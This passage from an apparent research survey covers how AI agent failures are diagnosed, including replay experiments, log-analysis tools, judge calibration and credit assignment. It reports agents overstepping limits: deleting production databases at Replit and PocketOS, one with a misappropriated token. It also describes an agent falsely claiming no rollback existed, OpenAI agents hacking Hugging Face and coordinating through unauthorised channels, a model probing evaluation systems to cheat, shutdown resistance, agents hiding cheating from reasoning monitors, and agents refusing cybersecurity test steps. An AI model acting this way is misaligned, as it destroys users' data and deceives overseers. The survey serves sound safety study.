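In one refuted case, the model had attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file. The agent had already opened that file, and instructing it to do so again didn't help. In an inconclusive case, the edit was an instruction for the browsing agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one page. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved how the agent handled PDFs, the same method solved three previously inconclusive cases.

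"Validated" and "refuted" are both somewhat too strong. *DoVer* has no control in which the agents continue from the same point with the original instruction, so some causes may have been validated only because the agents got lucky on the second try. A refuted cause may still be a real error, because the run may have contained another fatal error or the edit may have been a poor fix.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) skips the initial guess and tests almost every step. A language model suggests three small replacements for each step tested, and the step scores 1 if any of them turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. The method produced a repair for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) on maths problems, short Python programs and two kinds of web research. The paper doesn't report how many steps were confirmed or ruled out, but it reports that 68% to 84% of flagged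 steps had a validated repair, depending on the task. By the paper's formulas this should be 100%, because a step is flagged only when a repair works. The figure presumably depends on a further check that the formulas leave out.

The 555 repairs are weaker evidence than they look. Only the Python programs ran again. For the other tasks, a language model predicted or judged whether the change would have led to success. The model that wrote the repairs also saw the correct answer, though it was told not to use it directly. On one set of web questions, hiding the answer cut the share of proposed repairs that succeeded by 21 percentage points.

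Counting the best of three tries without a control adds another bias. If an agent would succeed in 20% of continuations anyway, it has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (1 − 0.8³). A harmless step could then easily score 1.

Luan and colleagues provide a better comparison. They replayed their 536 failures once each, intervening at a step where a monitor had flagged symptoms such as repetition or a broken constraint. This repaired 20.1% of the failures, compared with 3.7% when they intervened at a random step and 1.3% at the last step. Choosing the step carefully probably helped, but the interventions at flagged steps also included advice tailored to the symptom, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

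### What a successful repair does not prove

The step that researchers repair may not be the earliest cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could save the run. Both steps count as correct answers under their score, but only step 5 would count under a rule that requires the earliest cause.

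A late repair may also work because the diagnosing model did the agent's job. If the replacement is a correct final email, the agent has nothing difficult left to do. *AgenTracer* (2025), an earlier use of replay, finds the decisive step by replacing the agent's actions with guidance from an oracle that supplies the right action. This can show where expert help would have been enough, but not whether the agent could have chosen the right action itself.

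Re-running from an early step can also make that step look responsible for a failure it didn't cause, because the agent makes every later choice again too. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step by having the agent choose again there, without suggesting a better action. If the real mistake came at step 20, choosing again at step 3 gives the agent another chance to avoid it, so a harmless step 3 may appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still clearly improves the outcome. This finds the point after which failure became hard to avoid, which may come well after the error entered the run. ReplayRCA's control handles the problem more directly, because the later choices are new in both sets of continuations.

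When a failure needs two errors, such as a bug and a review that misses it, testing them separately makes each look fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a step's effect over every combination of keeping or re-choosing the other steps. In an artificial example with two planted errors, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third, irrelevant step almost nothing. Shah tested the method only on artificial examples like this one.

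### Can the replacement reveal the kind of error?

A successful repair doesn't show whether planning or execution was at fault, because the right action works in both cases. Consider again the shop that should refund the $60 a customer paid, and an agent that sends $80. Comparing several replacements at the refund step might reveal why. These are the results one would expect:

| Replacement | Agent meant to send $60 (execution error) | Agent knew the customer paid $60 but chose $80 (planning error) | Agent misread the payment as $80 (observation error) |
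|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the agent's own intention correctly | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Show the order record again, with the payment highlighted | Probably succeeds | Probably fails | Probably succeeds |
| Send $60 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Ordinary replay tests only the last row, where all three outcomes are the same. The first row identifies the execution error, and the second could then help separate a bad choice from a misreading. This is an inference from how replay works, and nobody seems to have tested it on whole tasks. It also depends on knowing what the agent intended, which usually means trusting its written reasoning.

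The closest test is in *PACT* (2026), which trains agents that operate phone apps. The researchers took 23 cases in which a model had stated a valid next step but then issued an app-launch command that didn't match it. They kept the screenshot, instruction and reasoning fixed, and had the original model and the trained version regenerate only the action. The original model was right in 13 cases and the trained version in all 23. Since the plan was the same, the trained model's gain came from better execution. The original model's 13 correct answers also show that a second try can easily look like a repair. However, the test only compared single actions with a reference answer. It didn't check whether the whole task succeeded or try changing the plan.

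Xiao and colleagues separate information problems from planning problems in a similar way. They leave the environment unchanged but give the agent an outdated or empty observation, then either refresh the observation or ask the agent to replan with what it already has. If a run that failed without this interference recovers after a refresh but not after replanning, the problem was probably the agent's information. It could still be unclear whether the agent misread good information or received bad information.

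In ReplayRCA, replacements that made the agent read something it had skipped averaged +41.1 points, and those that redid the faulty action averaged +46.5. This comparison gives only a rough hint about the kind of error, because the two groups involved different failures and redoing an action can repair any of the three kinds of error in the table.

### Where replay is impossible or unreliable

To replay a run from a given step, researchers must be able to restore the agent's environment to its state at that step. They can copy files and running programs in an isolated container, but they can't take back an email sent to a real customer or a message a colleague has read. Repeating the recorded actions may do further damage, such as paying a refund twice. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during agent training, therefore restores only files and running programs inside a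 sandbox and prevents agents from changing anything outside it. Shah likewise excludes real tools with side effects.

An ordinary log is often not enough to re-run an agent from a suspected step. Ma and colleagues couldn't replay the published Who&When logs because the logs contain the agents' messages but not the state needed to resume. They had to run the tasks again, collect new failures and save a checkpoint at every step. Adding checkpoints to an existing agent framework took considerable engineering work.

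Researchers can avoid repeating old actions by feeding the agent the recorded tool results up to the chosen step, as Luan and colleagues do. After that step the agent uses live tools, which may return different results than in the original run. In one of their replays, Wikipedia's rate limit blocked a request that had succeeded originally. Timing can also break a replay. When Bang and colleagues repeated recorded actions on a desktop, the screen sometimes stopped matching the recording. They tried each replay up to three times and excluded the cases that still failed, which may have made their sample somewhat easier than the original.

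Copies of a restored state can all behave identically and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies of each state always matched one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. Saving that position removed every difference. The scripted agent retried failed calls, so the final scores matched even before this fix, and comparing scores alone would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring and reporting how closely an unedited replay matches the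 original run.

The model's behaviour may not be reproducible. Shah notes that commercial models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness, although a local model with a fixed random seed can reproduce its output exactly. Running several continuations with a control accounts for this randomness, but providers also change their models over time, and extra runs can't recreate an old model.

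Replay may reveal no step that made success impossible, as Naagarajan and Streif found in 89% of their failures. But if the agent gave up early, replacing that decision could still lead to success.

Even where replay works, it may add little to a good log. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, an automatic method with full logs found the labelled step in 30.3% of runs, and letting it rerun the system raised this to 33.3%. The gain may understate the value of replay, since other steps may be just as repairable as the labelled one. Replay also takes a lot of computation. Canale and Soulis needed 6,258 continuations, including pilots, and chose small agents partly to keep those continuations fast.

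## What do trace-analysis tools do with large collections of logs?

Trace-analysis tools find the failures that recur across many logs and count them. Developers use these tools because replay tests only one failed run at a time, and most teams have far more failures than they could replay. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), HAL, a public ranking of AI agents, draws on 21,730 runs containing 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, which is more than anyone could read. The counts can be wrong if the logs are faulty or if the language model that reads them makes mistakes.

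### From raw logs to counts

In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) illustrate log analysis with cybersecurity tests in which agents had scored lower than expected. They first put the logs into a standard format and removed incomplete runs, which left 1,247 runs. They read some of these by hand and found agents that declined steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" caught only some of the refusals, because models refuse in many ways.

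The researchers then wrote a rubric, a set of definitions that a language model (the judge) uses to sort runs into categories. At first the judge sometimes continued the cybersecurity task instead of grading the run, so they stated its job more clearly. When they checked its labels, they found that some agents gave up by claiming the task was unsolvable, and they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include these cases. The judge's labels matched a researcher's 99% of the time, but refusals are probably easier to recognise than misread observations or bad plans.

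Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, lets the user ask a question in plain language, such as why a model fails on a certain benchmark. A coding agent turns the question into a series of steps, which the user can inspect. Some steps select runs from a database, and others have a language model read them. To group similar failures, one step summarises the mistakes in each run and a later step sorts the summaries into clusters. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model asked to compare two logs is likely to report a difference even if none exists, so such comparisons are only good for suggesting hypotheses.

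Transluce used Docent to examine why GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench. Transluce reports on 3Blue1Brown's recruiting page, *3b1b Talent*, that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one. Working too slowly was not a planning error as defined here, because the benchmark's instructions never mentioned a time limit and the agent therefore lacked the information it needed to plan its time.

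Judges sometimes claim that a log contains something it doesn't. Docent and similar tools can make the judge cite the passages behind each claim, so a reader can check the claim quickly. Citations help less with omissions, since a skipped test leaves no passage to cite.

### Four tools compared

Transluce's Docent had entered public alpha testing by June 2026, when Transluce released the tool's current way of building analyses (*Introducing Analysis Plans*, 2026). Inspect Scout is an open-source Python package from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs. Its users write small programs called scanners, which either search logs for text patterns or put a question about them to a language model. Meridian Labs released version 0.4.31 in May 2026. *Inspect Scout* (Meridian Labs, 2026) lists support for logs from other systems, including LangSmith, W&B Weave and Claude Code.

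The other two tools come with their own categories. AgentRx checks one failed run against automatically generated constraints to find the critical step. The MAST annotator, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present in a tutorial, takes the text of one run and marks whether each of MAST's 14 failure modes is present.

| Tool | Input | Unit of analysis | Output | Human checking | Can it re-run the agent? |
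|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docent | Uploaded runs with their scores and other metadata | Part of a run, a whole run or a collection | Tables, judgements and clusters, with cited passages | Users can approve steps and add their own labels | No, its analysis steps only read stored runs |
| Inspect Scout | Logs from Inspect and other systems | A message or a run | Tables of results, with explanations and message references | Compares results with a hand-labelled set | No |
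| AgentRx | A failed run, tool descriptions and any policy | A run, checked step by step | Constraint violations, the critical step and its category | Evidence for each violation, plus a hand-labelled benchmark | No |
| MAST annotator | The text of a run | A run | Yes or no for each failure mode | A separate set of 19 runs from a human agreement study | No |

Docent and Scout can separate planning errors from execution errors only if the user writes a rubric that does so. AgentRx already has categories for both, though their boundaries are slightly different.

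None of the four tools tests its diagnosis by replay. Docent's original aims were broader, and *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) described the first preview as a system for "analyzing and intervening on agent behavior".

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a newer package built on Scout, is for single runs that are too long to read. It places an agent's activities, token use and helper agents on one timeline, with links back to the log. Pilditch and colleagues tried it on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper. The run used 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work delegated to 79 helper agents. The timeline showed much operational work and writing but little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses, which a score for the finished paper would not have revealed.

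### IBM and Berkeley's diagnosis of IT-Bench agents

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 runs from IT-Bench, in which agents diagnose faults in simulated computer systems. Every run used an agent built with Codex and one of three models. Recall is roughly the share of correct causes that the agent named.

| Model | Runs | Average recall | Failure modes per failed run | Notable failures | Recommended fix |
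|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | Incorrect verification, up 52% in failed runs compared with successful ones | Require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before the agent can finish |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | Reasoning-action mismatch in 92% of failed runs; stopping too early, up 46% | Let a fixed program control when the run ends |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | Reasoning-action mismatch in 94% of runs; lost conversation history in 24% | Keep the context clean and detect errors early |

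More than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, because checking a metric again is a normal way to see whether a system is recovering. Without the comparison with successful runs, repetition could have looked like a major cause of failure.

Reasoning-action mismatch is the MAST mode closest to an execution error. Kimi K2 often identified the right next step and then ran an irrelevant or redundant command. If the labels are right, the two weaker models often identified the right step but failed to carry it out. But Sebin and colleagues report no human check of the labels on these runs, and a judge that finds the same fault in 94% of runs may be flagging it too readily. They also class incorrect verification as fatal in one part of the article and recoverable in another.

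The recommendations are plausible, but Sebin and colleagues did not test them on IT-Bench. To support changing an agent's structure, they cite earlier work in which such changes improved performance by up to 53%. In the tutorial by Cemri and colleagues, a gain of that size came from replacing a redundant agent with one the system lacked and giving the agents better memory. This shows that MAST labels can lead to a useful change, but it is little evidence that these three fixes would work.

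### A 13-point gap that the grader created

Reading logs can also show that a benchmark score is misleading. HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two harnesses, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and the Generalist, which was meant for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower, which suggests that making an agent general-purpose greatly reduces its accuracy.

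In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) used the published logs to trace the gap to the grader. The grader runs only when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and exited before either happened. The grader therefore scored only 51% of the Generalist's runs, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling's, and HAL recorded the unscored runs as failures.

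Liu graded the missing runs by the benchmark's rule, without re-running any agent. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap closed. Much of the gain came from tasks where the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an agent could pass them by doing nothing. But 23 of the newly passing runs were on tasks that required a change to the database, and the agent had made that change in each one. A judge told that these runs had failed would have looked for a planning or execution error to explain a failure that hadn't happened.

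The logs had another fault that could mislead a judge. To find the correct result, the grader ran the reference solution in the same environment, and HAL's records listed those actions as the agent's own. This affected 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problems within five weeks and added warnings to the site, but left the archived records and scores unchanged.

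### Checking a judge before trusting its counts

An LLM judge can be fairly accurate overall and still give misleading totals. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 in Docent to find airline tasks on which the benchmark itself was at fault. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks (70%), while the researchers' manual review found 25 (50%). GPT-5 caught 23 of those 25 but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks.

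A judge's mistakes can also favour one category over another. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) compares a judge with human labels on 200 wrong answers. The judge matched the human labels 85% of the time, but it labelled 16 of the 39 failures to use information as failures to find it. The figures also imply that it recognised at most one of the seven hallucinations. Each category therefore needs its own accuracy check.

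A developer can check the judge by hand-labelling a random sample of runs, including some that it did not flag. Reviewing only the flagged runs reveals false alarms but not misses. NIST, the US standards institute, reviewed every case of successful cheating that its own tool had found in agent tests, but warns that the tool may have missed others. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the judge's answers from the people labelling, and repeating the check whenever the developer changes the judge model.

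Suppose a judge reads 1,000 failed runs and labels 300 of them as planning errors. People then label a random sample of 200, with these invented results:

| | People: planning error | People: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: planning error | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Judge: something else | 4 | 136 | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The judge catches 36 of the 40 real planning errors, so its catch rate *s* is 0.90. It wrongly flags 24 of the other 160 runs, so its false-alarm rate *f* is 0.15. If the true share of planning errors is *θ*, the share *p* that the judge reports should be

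*p* = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*).

Solving for the true share gives

*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

This is a standard correction from 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language-model judges. Here it gives (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20, or about 200 planning errors instead of 300. The judge over-reports planning errors even though it catches most real cases, because the other kinds of failure are much more common and produce many false alarms.

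The hand-labelled sample gives the same answer directly, since 40 of 200 is also 20%. The formula becomes more useful when the developer changes the agent and collects another 1,000 failures. If the judge now flags 240, the corrected figure is (0.24 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.12, or 120 planning errors. The corrected count has fallen by 40%, while the judge's own count has fallen by only 20%. The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new runs, which may not hold if the developer has switched to a different model.

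The corrected totals are still rough. The false-alarm rate was estimated from only 160 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 21%. That uncertainty alone would put the first total between roughly 130 and 250. The correction can fail completely when it rests on fewer labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was based on three examples, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

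Many published checks of labels against human judgment are small. *MAD*, the public collection of MAST runs, has 1,642 labeled runs, but its human agreement study covers only 19, too few to estimate error rates for 14 failure modes. *Ask Your Advisor* reports that its MAST judge agreed with people on the main failure mode in 87.5% of the runs checked, which would be 35 of 40.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Three annotators working with Luan and colleagues agreed only moderately on the main category of failure (kappa 0.62). The rule for combining labels also affects the results. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) counts a failure as present if either of two annotators marks it, which produces higher totals than requiring both to agree.

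*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. On one set of conversations, the judge reported no defects. No formula can recover the missed defects from a count of zero, so only human review could show how many there were.

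## What can be established about real incidents?

The methods described so far require the agent's log and knowledge of what the agent should have done. When a deployed agent causes harm, outsiders often have neither. They can usually establish what the agent did from the records of the systems it changed, but it is much harder to establish why the agent did it.

### How an incident differs from a benchmark failure

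Unlike a failed benchmark run, a real incident has no grader and has lasting effects, so researchers usually cannot reset the environment and try again. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that the same request to an agent can have several acceptable outcomes, depending on the context and on who is asking. Replay could help distinguish a defect from bad luck, but it is rarely possible on live systems.

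The causes also include what people did, such as giving the agent its access, leaving a password where it could find it, or setting it an impossible task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a hacking test that had no solution because its staff had accidentally misconfigured it. In trying to cheat, the model went as far as running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, though it did no damage. Both the model's choice to do this and the misconfigured test were causes.

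### System, contextual and cognitive factors

The most developed framework for such cases comes from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They borrow from the investigation of aviation accidents, where analysts follow a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. They sort the causes into three groups and list the records an investigator needs for each:

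| Factors | What they cover | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, the harness | System documentation, change logs, harness logs |
| Contextual | The task description, the tools and their permissions, the information available | User prompts, web pages and emails the agent read, the state of each tool before and after |
| Cognitive | Errors in observation, understanding, decision-making or carrying out an action | The model's reasoning, replies and actions |

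The cognitive errors come last in the chain, and the system and contextual factors make them possible. Ezell and colleagues stress that they use "cognitive" only to group observable flaws, not to imply a human-like mind. Most of the errors they class as decision-making are planning errors by the definitions used here, and most of those they class as observation and understanding are observation errors. Their action category includes ignoring a tool's error message, which can be a recovery failure. They have no separate category for fabrication.

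Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had recognised them and complied anyway. The first would be roughly an observation error and the second a planning error. Determining which occurred would require Copilot's inputs and reasoning, which Microsoft had not published.

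Even private records may not last. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some Anthropic and OpenAI customers had agreements that the companies would store nothing. Public incident databases mostly rely on news reports, so they seldom contain logs.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit when the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was supposed to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, which Lemkin later recovered.

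The most widespread explanation came from the agent, which told Lemkin when he questioned it that it had panicked after its database queries returned nothing. SaaStr's account repeats the panic as part of what happened, though it puts the word in quotation marks. A log could show the empty query results and the deletion that followed, but not that the agent panicked.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. This claim is easier to check, and it was false. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes. If nothing in the agent's input suggested that a rollback was impossible, the agent made the claim up. SaaStr describes the claim as part of an attempt to hide the deletion, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A wrong guess would produce the same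 message, so the evidence for a deliberate lie is weak.

Breaking the freeze is harder to classify. Lemkin had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. If it was in the prompt when the agent ran the deletion, the agent either overlooked it (an observation error) or took it into account and went ahead anyway (a planning error). But the project had lasted nine days, and the harness may have shortened the history by then, removing the instruction. The agent later said it had violated the instruction, but this doesn't show that the instruction was in the prompt during the deletion, because Lemkin's questions may have reintroduced it.

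It is also unclear whether the agent knew the data was live. Replit used one database for both development and production, and Lemkin had not realised this. If the agent also assumed the databases were separate, it would have been wrong about the environment without misreading anything, although the freeze should have stopped it anyway.

The missing safeguards are much better established than the agent's reasons. Nothing separated test data from live data, and the freeze was only an instruction, which the software could not enforce. Masad announced separate databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. He also promised a post-mortem, according to NDTV, but the accounts of the cause here come mainly from Lemkin and the agent.

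### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

A similar case from April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer, PocketOS, and the hosting company, Railway, published detailed accounts. PocketOS makes software for car rental firms, and its founder describes the incident in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the Railway storage volume that held the production database.

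Railway's post-mortem, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the central facts. Both accounts print the same delete command, and both agree that the agent used a stored token and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. They differ on two other points:

- Backups: Crane wrote that the deletion had destroyed the volume's backups, and PocketOS first restored a copy that was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data. It explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that it also kept copies elsewhere.
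- Permissions: Crane wrote that every Railway token could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that this token had the broadest access.

Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, before the recovery, so his mistake about the backups is understandable. OECD's database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), repeats the mistake. The entry, which is labelled "AI generated", reports that the agent deleted all the backups after "misinterpreting a routine task", but neither first-hand account establishes that the agent misunderstood its task. Abdelwahab's statement that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" is also an inference, because the request Railway received would not have included the agent's reasoning.

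Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and published the reply as a confession. Its claims can be checked one at a time:

| The agent's claim | Record that would test it | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the volume | Railway's record of the request | Railway confirms it |
| Nobody asked it to | All the user's messages | Crane and Railway agree, but neither account includes the messages |
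| It did not read Railway's documentation | The pages and files it opened | None |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | Its reasoning before the command | None |
| It broke a rule against destructive commands | The system prompt and project rules | Crane considers the rules genuine, but the one quoted in full concerns commands for Git |

The agent wrote the confession after the event, in answer to an accusing question, so it could have worked out a plausible explanation from the conversation, as a human reader could. Crane nonetheless treats the confession as the agent being "on the record". The claim about guessing matters most for classifying the error, but it has the least support.

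Even so, calling this a planning error seems safe. If the agent believed it was deleting test data, it still chose to delete a volume using a token meant for something else, when it could have asked about the credentials. If it knew the data was live, the choice was worse. There may also have been a second error. An earlier tool output might have shown that the volume belonged to production, which would make this partly an observation error. Or the agent might have meant to delete one volume and entered another's identifier, which would be an execution error. The full log would probably be enough to distinguish these cases, but the delete command alone is not.

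The token granted far more access than the job needed, and no person had to approve the deletion. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

### An investigation with access to the developer

Outside investigators had much better access to the records after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises to study how the agents had coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

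Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, says that nearly all the investigation's data came from one week, and that the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but the investigation did not cover this. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the investigators could examine the cognitive errors far better than the system factors behind them.

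OpenAI's own technical report covers those factors in more detail. Two of its lessons are that agents commonly exploit flaws in how training and tests are scored, and that persistence, though useful, can make misaligned behaviour worse. The report also contains evidence of human failings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments and failed to act on others. Although OpenAI published these unflattering findings, it was investigating itself and had an interest in the result.

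METR, the research organisation that employs Wijk and Cotra, wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants these investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. With that access, they could test explanations that they cannot confirm from logs alone.

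### How far does written reasoning reveal a plan?

Reasoning that an agent wrote before it acted is better evidence than a later confession, because the agent did not yet have any harm to explain. If the agent had written "this volume is only used for testing" just before the PocketOS deletion, that would have supported the explanation that it had guessed wrong. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat on a coding evaluation by skipping the tests.

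OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* compared monitors that read a model's reasoning with monitors given only its actions. Reading the reasoning worked better in practical settings, and longer reasoning was usually more informative, but no approach was perfect. Models don't always write down what led to their answer. Training can make this worse, because a model penalised for writing about cheating may keep cheating but stop mentioning it.

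Newer models may reveal less about their misbehaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in the company's standard tests, the model's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight, including incident investigation, could get worse as AI systems become more capable.

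If an agent's reasoning contains a harmful plan and its actions match, the agent very likely had that plan. The absence of such a plan from the reasoning is only weak evidence that the agent had none, and weaker still for a model whose reasoning reveals little.

### A choice, a misunderstanding or a slip?

When people ask whether an agent meant to do harm, they are asking both whether it intended the act and whether it intended the damage. An agent can intend only the act, for example by deliberately deleting a volume while believing that the deletion is harmless.

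The sequence of actions often rules out a slip. The PocketOS agent had to find a token and write a request with it, and the OpenAI agents kept up their attack for days, so neither incident as a whole was a slip. At most, a single detail could have been one, such as the volume identifier in the PocketOS agent's request.

Separating a misunderstood instruction from a knowing violation usually takes an experiment. Palisade Research, a non-profit, found that some models working through maths problems sabotaged a script that was about to shut down their computer, which looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated this in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it treated finishing the problems as its main goal. When they changed the instructions to make clear that allowing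 the shutdown took priority, the sabotage disappeared in Gemini and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

This is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused the behaviour in that test, but it doesn't show that models never resist shutdown for other reasons. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that several models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to. Ambiguous instructions don't explain those cases well, though the models may still only have been trying to finish their tasks.

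Investigators could use the same method after an incident. For PocketOS, they could build a copy of the system with dummy data and run the same model many times, changing one fact at a time. In some runs the agent would be told that the volume held live data, and in others it would be explicitly told to delete nothing. If it left the volume alone when it knew the data was live, its confession that it had guessed wrongly would become much more believable. If it still deleted the volume, the confession would probably be wrong about the cause. The results would show what the model tends to do in that situation, but the reason for the original deletion would remain an inference.

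## How can a located error be turned into a training signal?

Training can stop an agent from repeating an error on later tasks because it changes the model, whereas repairing a failed run fixes only that run. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and an algorithm makes its actions more or less likely depending on the reward that followed. Agents typically get a reward only at the end of a run, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure. Deciding how much of the reward or blame each step deserves is called credit assignment.

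An outcome reward alone is a weak training signal because it scores all the steps together. If an agent makes seven sensible moves, goes wrong at step 8 and wanders until step 30, the failure counts against the sensible moves as much as against the error. Training on many attempts partly corrects this, since sensible moves also appear in successful runs. But long tasks have more steps to tell apart, and a weak agent may produce few successful runs for comparison.

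### Comparing runs that share a task or a state

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the results. The credit for attempt *i*, called its advantage, is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every step of the two successful attempts gets an advantage of +1.73, and every step of the six failed attempts gets −0.58. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

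Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, added a comparison between single steps. Their method, GiGPO, looks for moments when several attempts at a task were in the same state, such as the same page of search results, and compares what the agent did there. It scores each action by the reward that eventually followed, discounted by a factor γ for every step in between. It then subtracts the average score for that state and adds the result to the credit for the whole run:

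step credit = γ^(steps until the reward) × reward − average for the same state

total credit = run credit + ω × step credit.

Feng and colleagues set the weight ω to 1, and in some versions also divide the step credit by the standard deviation. They illustrate it with a shopping task. In one run, the agent clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. In another, it clicks "next page" and never finds the item. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 for the purchase, the credits at the results page would be:

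| Action | Steps until the reward | Discounted reward | Step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the right item | 1 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Click the wrong item, then go back | 3 | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Click "next page" | No reward | 0 | −0.60 |

The order is sensible, but the wrong click still receives positive credit because the agent recovered from it. GiGPO measures how soon success followed an action, which is only indirectly related to whether the action was an error.

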